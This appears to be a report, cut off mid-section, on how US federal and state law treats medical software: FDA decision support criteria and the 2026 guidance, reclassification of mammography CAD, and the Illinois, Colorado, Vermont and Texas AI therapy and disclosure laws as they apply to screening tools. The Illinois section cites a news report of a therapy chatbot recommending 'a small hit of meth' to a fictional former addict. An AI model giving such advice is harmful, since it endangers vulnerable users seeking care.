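The FDA exempts software for storing and displaying data only if it does nothing else. A program that displays a lab result falls within the definition of a medical device if it also interprets the result and raises an alarm.

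The clause on decision support depends on whether a doctor can check the software's reasoning. A commentator quoted in Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* called this a "common-sense notion," explaining that if the physician can see all the underlying information, the software is only supporting the physician's work.

Congress also limited these exclusions. The government can restore oversight of an excluded function if it finds, after public notice and comment, that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The exclusion for decision support also doesn't apply to software that meets the legal test for the highest risk class. In *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions*, the law firm Akin Gump warned that many decision support functions could still be regulated.

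### The four criteria for decision support

Decision support software is excluded from the device definition only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Each criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to do.

- **Input.** The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
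- **Medical information.** It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- **Clinician user.** It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
- **Reviewable basis.** It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

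The input criterion mostly determines whether older diagnostic software qualifies for the exclusion. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, and so does a note that a detection program left twelve marks on a mammogram, but the mammogram itself is an image. Software can therefore qualify if it analyzes the report but not if it analyzes the mammogram.

Measurements are harder to classify because the FDA distinguishes a single reading from a pattern. One laboratory blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Vital signs a nurse records at separate visits generally don't form a pattern by themselves, whereas hourly heart rate and oxygen readings do, even if the software takes them from the patient's record. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two and has not set a cutoff.

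Showing the formula is not enough to meet the reviewable-basis criterion. The FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians in plain language which inputs the software needs, how they built and tested it, and what data they used. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion however good its documentation is, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to read it. The agency bases its reasoning on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which grows stronger under time pressure.

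The next table applies the January 2026 guidance to the six example tools. The FDA lists image detection software and sepsis alarms as devices; the other entries are interpretations of the guidance.

| Tool | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 on paper | Outside the software rules | Not software |
| PHQ-9 on a tablet, for a clinician | Not a device, or a device under enforcement discretion | The clinician can see nine answers and redo the sum |
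| Fixed-rule sepsis alarm | Device | Urgent warning of a life-threatening condition |
| Logistic regression sepsis score that triggers an alert | Device | The same |
| 1990s mammography CAD | Device | Analyzes a medical image |
| Retinal neural network | Device | Analyzes a medical image |
| Chatbot on a large language model | Depends on intended use | A device if its maker intends it to recommend treatment to patients; possibly not if it gives clinicians advice they can check |

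The FDA would treat the two sepsis tools the same way, although a definition of AI based on inference would probably cover the regression and probably not the fixed rule. The FDA doesn't need to know where the weights came from, because a nurse has equally little time to question either alarm.

Whether the FDA regulates a chatbot depends on what it does and who uses it. Giving patients general health information is not a device function, but giving a patient a recommendation about their own diagnosis or treatment is. A text-based tool for doctors can meet all four criteria for exemption from device regulation if it works from the patient's record and shows its sources. A much more capable program that reads a mammography report may therefore not need FDA authorization, even though a mammography program from 1998 does.

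### What changed in January 2026

The FDA took nearly six years to finalize its first interpretation of the 2016 criteria. It published a draft, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software*, in 2017 and announced a second in September 2019. In the second draft, the agency promised enforcement discretion for some lower-risk software. It dropped that category from the final guidance in September 2022, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site.

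The 2022 version was also stricter about the clinician-user criterion. The FDA decided that a program supports a clinician only if it offers options, so a program that gave a single specific answer was a device. A probability or risk score for a particular disease counted as such an answer. The law firm McDermott concluded in its summary, *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*, that the agency would now oversee many products that makers had thought exempt. Another firm, King & Spalding, argued in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) that the agency had added conditions to the criterion that are not in the statute.

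The objection has merit, because the statute refers to "recommendations" and does not require a list of them. The rule was also hard to follow. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that developers seemed to have to offer several options even when only one was clinically appropriate.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance, and it reissued the new guidance with minor corrections on January 29. The agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion over software that gives a single specific answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, stress that this concession is legally limited. The FDA still holds that such software fails the clinician-user criterion, and it could reverse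 its decision not to act.

The agency also deleted its statement that risk scores fail the criterion. This matters for older software, since many clinical scores are regressions that output one probability. The FDA's examples show how it now divides them:

- Software may predict a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. If it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it.
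- Software may recommend one FDA-approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. If it also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will regulate it.
- Software may turn a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a specific diagnostic recommendation for a professional to revise. If it derives the findings from the image, the FDA will regulate it.

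The last pair is the most relevant to old and new software. Summarizing findings in prose is a typical task for a language model, while CAD software has been finding them in images since the 1990s.

Two smaller changes help developers. Information can now count as medical information even if it isn't the sort that clinicians normally discuss, as long as accepted sources support its relevance. Developers can also describe their algorithms in more general terms. Gonzalez and Newberger think the 2022 disclosure recommendations were "virtually impossible to meet".

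The revision left the main boundaries in place. Software is still a device if it analyzes images or signals, raises urgent alarms, or makes recommendations to patients or caregivers, though older policies may exempt the last group from enforcement. The FDA did remove most references to urgency from its discussion of the clinician-user criterion, but Gonzalez and Newberger see no practical effect, because software for urgent situations fails the reviewable-basis criterion anyway.

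Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI. But the guidance barely mentions AI, listing it with expert panels and statistical modeling among the methods a developer might disclose.

### How CAD moved to a lower risk class

Once software counts as a device, its risk class determines what its maker has to do. Class I devices, such as medical gloves, must meet general controls, including registration, quality systems, labeling rules and reports of harm. Class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type, and most need 510(k) clearance, which is based on equivalence to an existing product. Class III devices need premarket approval, in which the FDA fully reviews each product's own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

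A new type of device starts in class III by default if nothing like it was on the market before May 28, 1976. This rule put mammography CAD in class III. The FDA gave the ImageChecker premarket approval in 1998, and similar detection programs remained in class III for about two decades. A maker could not claim equivalence to the ImageChecker, as it could have with a class II device.

In June 2018, the FDA proposed moving these programs to class II and received only two comments. It adopted the change in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), which was published in the Federal Register on January 22 and took effect on February 21. The change covers software that marks possible breast cancers on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays.

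Trade coverage has caused some confusion about the date. Carey's *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software* describes a June order, issued about seven years after a 2018 proposal. That order concerns a different type of device, which both detects and characterizes abnormalities.

The FDA cited these programs' safety record as a reason for the 2020 change. In the ten years before the proposal, it had received no reports of harm or malfunction involving them. The only recall concerned a program that its maker had distributed without approval. *FDA classifies three radiology devices*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, adds that the FDA had compared the programs with detection programs already in class II and found similar safety profiles.

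This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Reporting systems are good at detecting injuries such as burns from a machine. But if a CAD program fails to mark a cancer that the radiologist also misses, the radiologist has little reason to blame the program, and the patient may never learn that a program was used.

The special controls address this partly by requiring evidence before a product goes on sale. A maker must describe its algorithm and its limitations, and show through testing that the software improves the performance of clinicians who use it. The test cases must include enough patients from important subgroups to estimate performance for each. The maker must also train users and tell them when the program may fail.

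A commenter asked the FDA to add data collection after sale where necessary, regular retraining of clinicians, and a defined process for checking that the software still performs as expected. The FDA declined, writing that the general and special controls were sufficient and that it could order studies after sale in some circumstances. It left makers to consider how performance might change over time. That puts much of the burden of detecting data drift on companies, although changes in patients or scanners first show up in the clinic.

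The order also shows how closely the FDA ties its rules to how software is used. It has separate regulations for software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist, software that helps diagnose a lesion, and software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, though all three may run the same kind of neural network on the same images.

After reclassification, new CAD detection products still need 510(k) clearance, but their makers can now compare them with an earlier product. For a new low- or moderate-risk type with no earlier product to compare, the De Novo route lets the FDA assign class I or II directly. Carey reports that later makers can then compare their products with the first one and avoid the longer process.

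### International categories and planned changes

Regulators from several countries have tried to sort software by risk more directly. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, to which the FDA belongs, defined software as a medical device (SaMD) as software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a hardware device. The Forum's framework places each product in a category from I, the lowest, to IV:

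| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

"Drives care" covers software that helps clinicians diagnose or decide what to do next, and "informs care" covers software that only supplies information. A sepsis alarm would probably fall in category III, since sepsis is critical and the alarm prompts action. A tablet PHQ-9 that only reports its total to a therapist would probably fall in category I. The table's categories, like the FDA's classes, don't depend on which technique the software uses.

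These categories are separate from the FDA's three classes and don't determine a product's route to market in the United States. The FDA drew on the framework in its 2019 draft guidance on decision support but removed it from the 2022 version, according to the National Law Review.

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker clear future software changes in advance. It describes the intended changes, sets a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a neural network that reads retinal photographs might plan to retrain it for a new camera and commit to a minimum accuracy on photographs from that camera. If the FDA authorizes the plan and the new version passes the test, the maker can release it without another submission. A change outside the plan, such as adding a second eye disease, falls under the ordinary rules. Makers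 of older products who want a plan have to submit one for review.

The FDA's requirements for a product don't depend on whether the agency calls it "AI-enabled". The agency's public list of such devices is an index and creates no duty by itself. An old CAD program that the FDA's search missed is subject to the same requirements as a listed program of the same type. The 2020 order describes the software as having "pattern recognition and data analysis capabilities", and the special controls apply whether those capabilities come from hand-picked features or a deep neural network.

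### How well the line works

The FDA's treatment of sepsis alarms and its separation of security software from diagnostic software suggest that legislators should regulate software by its purpose and potential harm, regardless of technique. But the agency itself only partly follows that principle when deciding which software to regulate.

The input criterion sorts software by the data it reads, which is a poor measure of risk. A radiologist can judge a spot marked by a CAD program within seconds, while an oncologist may need hours to properly check a list of drugs ranked by software from a database of clinical trials. Yet the CAD program is always a device, and the drug program can be exempt if it makes the studies available and explains the ranking. The best argument for the criterion is that it is relatively easy to apply and that the FDA already oversaw image software when Congress wrote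 the criterion.

Although the statute names no technique, the reviewable-basis criterion also favors simple methods because they are easier to explain. That may be reasonable, but developers of very old tools may lack records of how those tools were built and tested.

Intended use leaves another gap, because it depends heavily on the maker's own statements. The FDA has changed its position on how much those statements matter for wearable sensors. In a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, the agency said that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosis, however the company markets it. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on wellness products to accept such estimates if makers offer them solely for wellness and meet other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger, who thought the letter's position was weak, call the reversal a "pendulum swing".

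Some tools have no commercial maker. Under the 2022 policy, a doctor who creates a medical app solely for use in a practice is not a manufacturer, even if colleagues in the same group use it. The doctor becomes one by promoting the app to other doctors generally. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers build and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

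The FDA has repeatedly been slow to update its software classifications. It did not bring its regulations into line with the 2016 Act until April 2021. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Updates the Regulatory Definitions of Certain Software Types* reports that the agency had to amend eight regulations, and that the delay was at times "a source of confusion" over whether new software needed clearance. Mammography CAD stayed in the highest risk class until 2020.

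The 2026 revision was much faster, but the FDA issued it without asking for public comment. Critics who had found the 2022 version too strict now have different complaints. The National Law Review notes that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger can't tell at what time horizon, between 24 hours and the indefinite future, a risk prediction starts to need review. They also ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since unvalidated risk scores could mislead doctors. Their concern carries more weight because their firm had often found the FDA too cautious about low-risk software.

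Generative AI has again raised the question of which software counts as a medical device. In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper outlining a risk framework. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the framework's two axes as how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over software that can perform a doctor's duties.

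The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. The Chamber supports the two axes in principle but asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for software that falls outside the statutory definition.

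## What do the AI therapy laws do to mental health screening tools?

In Illinois, whether clinicians may use a depression screening program can depend on their license. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect on August 1, 2025, restricts how licensed therapists use any software that meets the inference definition of AI, but those restrictions don't apply to physicians. Read literally, the law bars a psychologist from running a program that a psychiatrist may run on the same patient.

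The act's supporters talked mostly about chatbots. *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, cites a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. In the release, Bob Morgan, the bill's House sponsor, warned of "unqualified, unlicensed chatbots". But the release also gives a second aim, to protect the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers. Software that assesses patients could threaten those jobs even if it doesn't converse with them.

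### How the ban on detection got into the bill

The bill originally had no ban on detecting mental states. According to the Illinois General Assembly's record of *HB1806* (2025), the version that Morgan filed in January 2025 barred therapists from using AI to make independent decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or write treatment plans that nobody reviewed. A month later, Morgan filed an amendment that added the detection ban and a definition of AI. A House committee adopted it by voice vote on March 12, along with a second amendment that removed physicians from the list of licensed professionals. The Senate changed the definition of AI in May. Nobody in either chamber voted against the bill.

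The record gives no reason for the detection ban. In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, a researcher who blogs as levon003 (2025) suggests that legislators probably did want to stop software from analyzing notes or session recordings to work out a patient's mental state. Supposed emotion-reading programs already exist, but levon003 considers reading emotions with software close to impossible and ethically risky. Kyle Hillman of the National Association of Social Workers' Illinois chapter, which helped develop the bill, told the news service The Center Square that AI tools could help with documentation or scheduling but not with "diagnosing trauma".

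Part of the act's reach beyond chatbots may therefore have been deliberate. The rest may have been accidental, because the sponsors' comments in the press release concern bots giving dangerous advice and do not mention questionnaires, risk scores or FDA-authorized devices.

### What the act prohibits

The Illinois General Assembly defined therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. An assessment therefore counts as therapy even if the client never returns for treatment. The list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counselors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists and advanced practice psychiatric nurses. They may use AI only for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, or for supplementary support, such as keeping records. They may not allow AI to:

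- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in "any form of therapeutic communication"
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
- "detect emotions or mental states"

A psychologist can comply with the rule on decisions by making them personally, and with the rule on treatment plans by reviewing each one. The ban on detection has no exception for human review, so neither precaution satisfies it.

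The licensing agency can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If each screening counted as one, a psychologist who screened 200 clients in a year would face a maximum penalty of $2 million. The agency would be very unlikely to seek that much, but a small practice can't easily rule it out.

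### A psychologist in Chicago with three tools

The act allows a psychologist in Chicago to give clients a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, on paper. For the reasons given earlier, it probably also allows a tablet that adds up the answers. But levon003, who is not a lawyer, reads the definition as covering even the simplest programmed rules, if-else statements. If that were right, the tablet would probably violate two of the four bans, because the client answers its questions in writing for the purpose of diagnosis, and the total indicates how depressed the client has been.

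Suppose the psychologist switches to a depression screen based on machine learning. The client answers questions on a tablet, and a model fitted to data from past patients returns a probability of depression. The program is probably AI under the act. Its purpose is to find out whether the client is depressed, and persistent low mood is a mental state in the ordinary sense. Read literally, the act forbids this use, even if the psychologist checks the result, interviews the client and makes the diagnosis alone.

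Having the client type answers into the program creates a second problem. The act defines therapeutic communication as any interaction in a professional setting, including written interactions, "intended to diagnose, treat, or address" a mental health concern. The psychologist could avoid this problem by asking the questions in person and entering the answers, but the ban on detection would still apply.

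A narrower reading of "detect" is reasonable. The act uses "diagnose" elsewhere, so legislators could have prohibited AI from diagnosing if they had meant to. "Emotions or mental states" could instead refer to passing conditions, such as fear or anger, that software claims to read from a face or a voice. Under that reading, software that screens for a disorder defined by weeks of symptoms would be lawful.

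But published descriptions of the act mostly suggest otherwise. The law firm Roetzel & Andress advises that AI may not assess a patient's "mental health status or mood". A page about the law from the Illinois Senate Democrats gives "assessing a patient's mental state" as an example of a forbidden therapeutic decision. Neither description binds a court, and both treat assessment as a therapeutic decision, which the act forbids only when AI makes it independently. Still, a lawyer would probably advise a psychologist that the screen is not worth the risk.

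The third tool is software that the FDA has authorized as an aid in diagnosing autism. Suppose it combines a parent's answers with measurements from a video of the child, and reports whether the results are consistent with autism. The act has no exemption for FDA-authorized products. But autism is a lasting developmental condition, so it fits the words "emotions or mental states" less well than depression does. And the psychologist makes the diagnosis, so the software makes no independent decision.

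How the software collects information may matter more here. If the parent answers questions in an app, the agency could treat this as direct therapeutic communication, but only if it counted the parent as a client. If the psychologist conducts the interview and the software only analyzes the results, the use is much easier to defend. Software that judged the child's emotions from facial expressions would again conflict with the ban on detection.

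### Can "supplementary support" rescue a screening tool?

Supplementary support means tasks that assist a therapist without involving therapeutic communication. The act's examples include "analyzing anonymized data to track client progress or identify trends", if a licensed professional reviews the work. A clinic could use this provision to score anonymized records for depression and see whether its clients were improving. The example doesn't fit screening a particular client, because the psychologist has to know whose result it is.

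The examples are not exhaustive, so analyzing an identified client's answers could also qualify as supplementary support. There is a good argument that the autism aid qualifies, since diagnosing is one of the services that supplementary support can assist. But qualifying isn't enough for the depression screen, because a use must count as administrative or supplementary support and also avoid all four bans.

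The provision supports reading "detect" narrowly. Software can hardly track a client's progress in therapy without inferring something about how the client feels, so if every such inference were a forbidden detection, the provision's example would permit very little. The agency could reasonably answer that anonymized data reveal no particular person's mental state, since the drafters chose the word "anonymized".

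The Illinois law also lists therapy notes as supplementary support. *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025) concludes that this covers ambient scribes, programs that record a session and use generative AI to draft the clinician's notes. A language model that can hallucinate is therefore allowed to record and summarize an entire session, while a fixed formula that converts a client's answers into a probability is probably forbidden. If a scribe writes that the client "seemed anxious", it is unclear whether the agency would treat that as detecting an emotion.

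Therapists need a client's written consent for supplementary support only if they record or transcribe the session. Silverboard and Santana, however, describe consent as a condition of all supplementary support, and the Illinois Senate Democrats write on their page that therapists must notify patients of any use of AI. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), another law firm's analysis, gives the narrower rule in its answers to common questions, which matches the law's text. Consent wouldn't make the depression screen legal, because a client can't waive the ban on detection.

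### Why a psychiatrist can use all three

The list of licensed professionals ends with anyone else the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician". A psychiatrist is a physician, so neither the four bans nor the limit to administrative and supplementary support applies. A psychiatrist may therefore use the paper questionnaire, the depression screen and the autism aid, subject to the ordinary rules of medical practice and device law.

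The exclusion seems to have had little to do with screening. In *Illinois’ new AI therapy ban has a loophole*, Chambers (2025), a psychiatry resident, writes that the state medical society appears to have objected to the bill, and links the objection to consent for ambient scribes. Chambers thinks patients lose out, since a doctor can use generative AI to record and summarize a psychiatric interview without following the act's consent procedure.

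The act lets only licensed professionals offer therapy to the public, so if physicians are not licensed professionals, psychiatrists are barred from offering it. Courts are unlikely to accept that result, because the exclusion of physicians was plainly meant to relieve them of the act's duties. But if judges have to depart from the text to protect psychiatrists, psychologists can reasonably ask them to consider the act's purpose elsewhere.

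The exclusion makes the spillover smaller than it first appears, because the act does not cover the software that family doctors and pediatricians use to screen many patients for depression and autism. It does apply to psychologists, who specialize in assessment, and to psychiatric nurses, who may work beside psychiatrists and see similar patients. In a mixed practice, the psychiatrist could order the depression screen and give the psychologist the result. It is unclear whether the psychologist would then be "allowing" AI to detect a mental state, and the answer might depend on who ordered the test.

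An online service that diagnoses depression counts as therapy under the act, so a company may not offer one directly to the public without a licensed professional, whatever technique the software uses. Self-help and educational materials are exempt if they don't purport to offer therapy. A website that publishes the PHQ-9 and suggests that people who score above a certain level see a doctor is probably allowed.

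### Does the purpose clause narrow the ban?

The act is meant to keep consumers safe from providers who lack a license or proper qualifications, and its purpose clause places "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" among them. A psychologist could argue that the bans should therefore be read to cover software that acts as a therapist without supervision, but not a licensed psychologist's use of an established test. When the wording of a law that imposes penalties is uncertain, courts also tend to read it narrowly.

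The argument works best for the autism aid, which the FDA reviewed before it went on sale and which is a regulated product in any ordinary sense. It works less well for the depression screen, which may not count as a device under the FDA's 2026 guidance. If it doesn't, an exception for "regulated" AI would protect the autism aid but leave the screen forbidden.

The bans themselves weaken this argument because they aren't limited to unregulated AI and they apply to licensed professionals. If the act covered only unsupervised software, its detailed rules for therapists would be mostly unnecessary. A purpose clause can help a court choose between two plausible meanings of "detect", but the court can't use it to add a device exemption that the legislature left out.

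The purpose clause is therefore a good defense for the autism aid and a weaker one for the depression screen, but no court has considered either.

### Colorado and Vermont wrote screening in

Later legislatures borrowed the structure of the Illinois act but changed the parts that cause problems for screening. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), which took effect on August 12, 2026, has an inference-based definition of AI as broad as the one in Illinois, but it does not ban detecting emotions or mental states. Its list of supplementary support includes collecting mental health information through "mood rating scales", intake questionnaires, symptom tracking and "similar, structured data collection tools". A PHQ-9 on a tablet is therefore allowed even if it counts as AI.

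The Colorado list mentions collecting answers but not scoring them. But supplementary support also includes analyzing data to track a client's progress, and Colorado dropped the requirement that the data be anonymized. The therapist must review the software's outputs.

Colorado also lets therapists use AI in diagnosis under certain conditions. *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026), a trade article from Digital Health Insights, quotes the clause that bars therapists from using AI to provide or guide diagnosis. The clause goes on to allow these uses if AI communicates therapeutically with a client only while the therapist is taking part in real time, and generates recommendations or treatment plans only with the therapist's review and approval. A psychologist in Denver who runs the machine-learning depression screen, checks the result and then talks to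 the client should be within the law.

The Colorado law exempts FDA-authorized products for delivering behavioral health interventions that do not "diagnose or treat mental health disorders". The autism aid doesn't qualify because its purpose is to help with a diagnosis, so it has to meet the same conditions as the depression screen. Colorado therapists, including those who use no AI, must also give every new client written information about the limits on AI.

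Vermont legislators moved away from the Illinois wording over successive drafts. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) first barred mental health professionals from using AI to "detect emotions or mental states", and it also applied to physicians. The next version dropped that ban. It prohibited AI from making therapeutic decisions independently, but specified that "algorithmic risk scoring" under a professional's supervision was not such a decision.

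The final version is shorter and aims mainly at companies. They may not offer mental health services to the public unless a mental health professional provides the services or the services are part of an approved study. Professionals may use AI tools that comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, as long as they review and approve the services. The act also expressly allows FDA-authorized software as a medical device if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends it. That exception depends on the FDA's decisions, but the general permission for professionals also covers the depression screen.

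The Vermont law took effect on June 17, 2026. The legislature asked the state's AI advisory council to recommend further action by January 15, 2027, so the permission may not be final.

The table compares the three states. The entries are interpretations of the statutes, since no court has ruled on any of these uses.

| Tool | Illinois psychologist | Illinois psychiatrist | Colorado psychologist | Vermont psychologist |
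|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 on paper | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| PHQ-9 on a tablet | Probably allowed, because it is probably not AI | Allowed | Allowed; the law lists questionnaires | Allowed with review |
| Machine-learning depression screen | Forbidden on a literal reading | Allowed | Allowed with review | Allowed with review |
| FDA-authorized autism aid | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed with review | Allowed if prescribed or recommended |

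### The other states

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 10, 2026. Their laws affect screening tools in quite different ways.

Maine's law took effect on July 29, 2026. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes three prohibitions that match those in the first draft of the Illinois bill, and mentions no ban on detection. If that summary is complete, a Maine psychologist could defend the depression screen as supplementary support. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports that offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice in Maine.

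Rhode Island also requires a licensed professional, and bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans. A screening tool that leaves the decision to the therapist should comply with those rules. Becker's gives the start date as January 1, 2027, but Manatt Health lists the state's consent rules as effective from June 22, 2026.

Nevada's 2025 law restricts companies as well as clinicians. It bars AI companies from presenting their software as capable of providing mental health care, according to *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*, a comparison by the law firm HeplerBroom. It also addresses programs that would "constitute the practice of professional mental or behavioral health care" if a person did the same thing. Software that tells a user "you have depression" could meet that description. Software that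 gives a score to a psychologist carries less legal risk, though the psychologist's own use may raise separate questions. Penalties run up to $15,000 per violation, according to Quartz (2026).

Tennessee took the simplest approach with SB 1580, which has been in force since July 1, 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying AI presented as being, or being able to act as, a qualified mental health professional. The depression screen and the autism aid can stay on the market unless their makers advertise them that way. Tennessee avoids restricting these older tools partly because its law covers less, and it does little about a chatbot that is accurately described but gives dangerous advice.

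Utah's 2025 law covers only chatbots that hold the kind of confidential conversation a client might have with a therapist. These chatbots may operate if they disclose that they are software. According to Quartz, the law excludes scripted tools such as guided meditation apps, so it presumably excludes questionnaires with fixed questions too.

Two other measures deal with assessment directly. A Texas rule prohibits licensed behavior analysts, many of whom work with autistic children, from using AI as the sole basis for an assessment. A California bill, pending in July 2026, would require therapists to tell patients and get their consent before using AI for triage or screening. Manatt Health considered it potentially the most restrictive law on AI in mental health. For screening tools, though, the consent requirement would be much less restrictive than the Illinois ban, because a psychologist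 could comply and still use the tool.

### What has happened since the Illinois act passed

The products known to have left Illinois are chatbots. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports that people in the state could no longer set up a profile on Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy. A message in the app blamed "misguided legislation" and urged users to email their legislators (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Another chatbot, Earkick, stayed on the market, and its maker changed how it described the product. In *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, published by the University of Illinois's public affairs institute (IGPA), the law scholar took the departures as a sign that the act was working but doubted that a $10,000 penalty would deter larger companies.

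No public report describes a company withdrawing a screening questionnaire, depression score or diagnostic aid from Illinois or any other state with an AI therapy law. As of December 2026, no penalties or lawsuits over such tools appear to have been reported, and the Illinois agency appears to have issued no guidance on what "detect" means.

The absence of cases is only partly reassuring, because a psychologist who stops using a program has no reason to announce it, and a clinic that never buys one leaves no record. Most therapists may instead have carried on as before. levon003 expected practices not to report tools that lack an "AI" label and don't perform one of the four forbidden tasks. An old scoring program may have no AI label, and a therapist may not realize that it could be detecting a mental state.

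Lawyers have given more cautious advice. Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health* recommends that providers list all their AI tools, classify each one by function and disable prohibited features for users in Illinois. Listing the tools is the hard step for older software, because a practice may not know how the software produces its scores. AEI, a think tank, complained that the act offers little guidance on borderline products such as journaling apps that track mood. The act also offers little guidance on screening tools, and a short statement from the agency could settle most of the uncertainty.

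Legislators have so far focused on research rather than routine screening. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5003* (2026), also sponsored by Morgan, would exempt AI-assisted therapy within approved research programs until 2030. It would let an academic medical center study an AI therapist, but it would not help a psychologist who wants to use a depression screen in ordinary practice. The House sent the bill to a subcommittee on health care AI in March 2026. Its findings describe the original act's objectives as "consumer protection", which slightly supports the narrower reading of the bans, though this is one sponsor's description, written after the act passed.

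## What must a Texas doctor tell patients about detection software?

Two 2025 laws require Texas doctors to tell patients when they use AI to help diagnose them. Neither law prohibits detection software. SB 1188, in force since September 1, 2025, covers AI in diagnosis, while HB 149, in force since January 1, 2026, covers AI in health care generally. They have different deadlines and penalties, and only HB 149 defines AI.

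### A records law with a clause on diagnosis

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, which mostly concerns electronic health records, permits health care practitioners to use AI "for diagnostic purposes", which include recommending a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record. A practitioner who uses AI this way "must disclose the practitioner's use of that technology to the practitioner's patients". The practitioner must also act within the scope of their license, break no other law, and review all records created with AI to the standards of the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors.

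By then, radiologists had used detection software for more than 25 years without any such permission. The bill as introduced covered AI for "diagnostic or other purposes", but the Texas Legislature narrowed the section to diagnosis, the use closest to detection software, before passing it. The text doesn't show whether legislators were thinking of old products or new ones.

SB 1188 doesn't define AI, so a court would probably look to the term's ordinary meaning. A clinic could argue that most Texans in 2025 took "AI" to mean chatbots, but the law connects the term with diagnosis, and the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices goes back to the 1990s and includes mammography software. HB 149 does define AI, but its definition applies only to its own part of the Texas code and to statutes that refer to it.

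The law excludes nursing homes, assisted living facilities and several other kinds of care provider from its definition of "covered entity", so its penalties do not apply to them. Doctors who work for these providers are still covered, because the definition includes individual practitioners.

### A notice that began with government chatbots

HB 149 uses the inference definition and requires courts to interpret the act broadly. It requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are "interacting with an artificial intelligence system". A later clause requires health care providers to make the same disclosure whenever an AI system "is used in relation to health care service or treatment".

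Lawyers and medical groups disagree about how far that clause reaches. In *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, a Texas Medical Association article, Pierce (2025) describes the duty as applying when the patient "interacts with" AI. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025), likewise advises providers to assess whether their systems interact with patients in a way that requires notice. On that reading, a clinic need not notify patients about CAD, because they never interact with the software.

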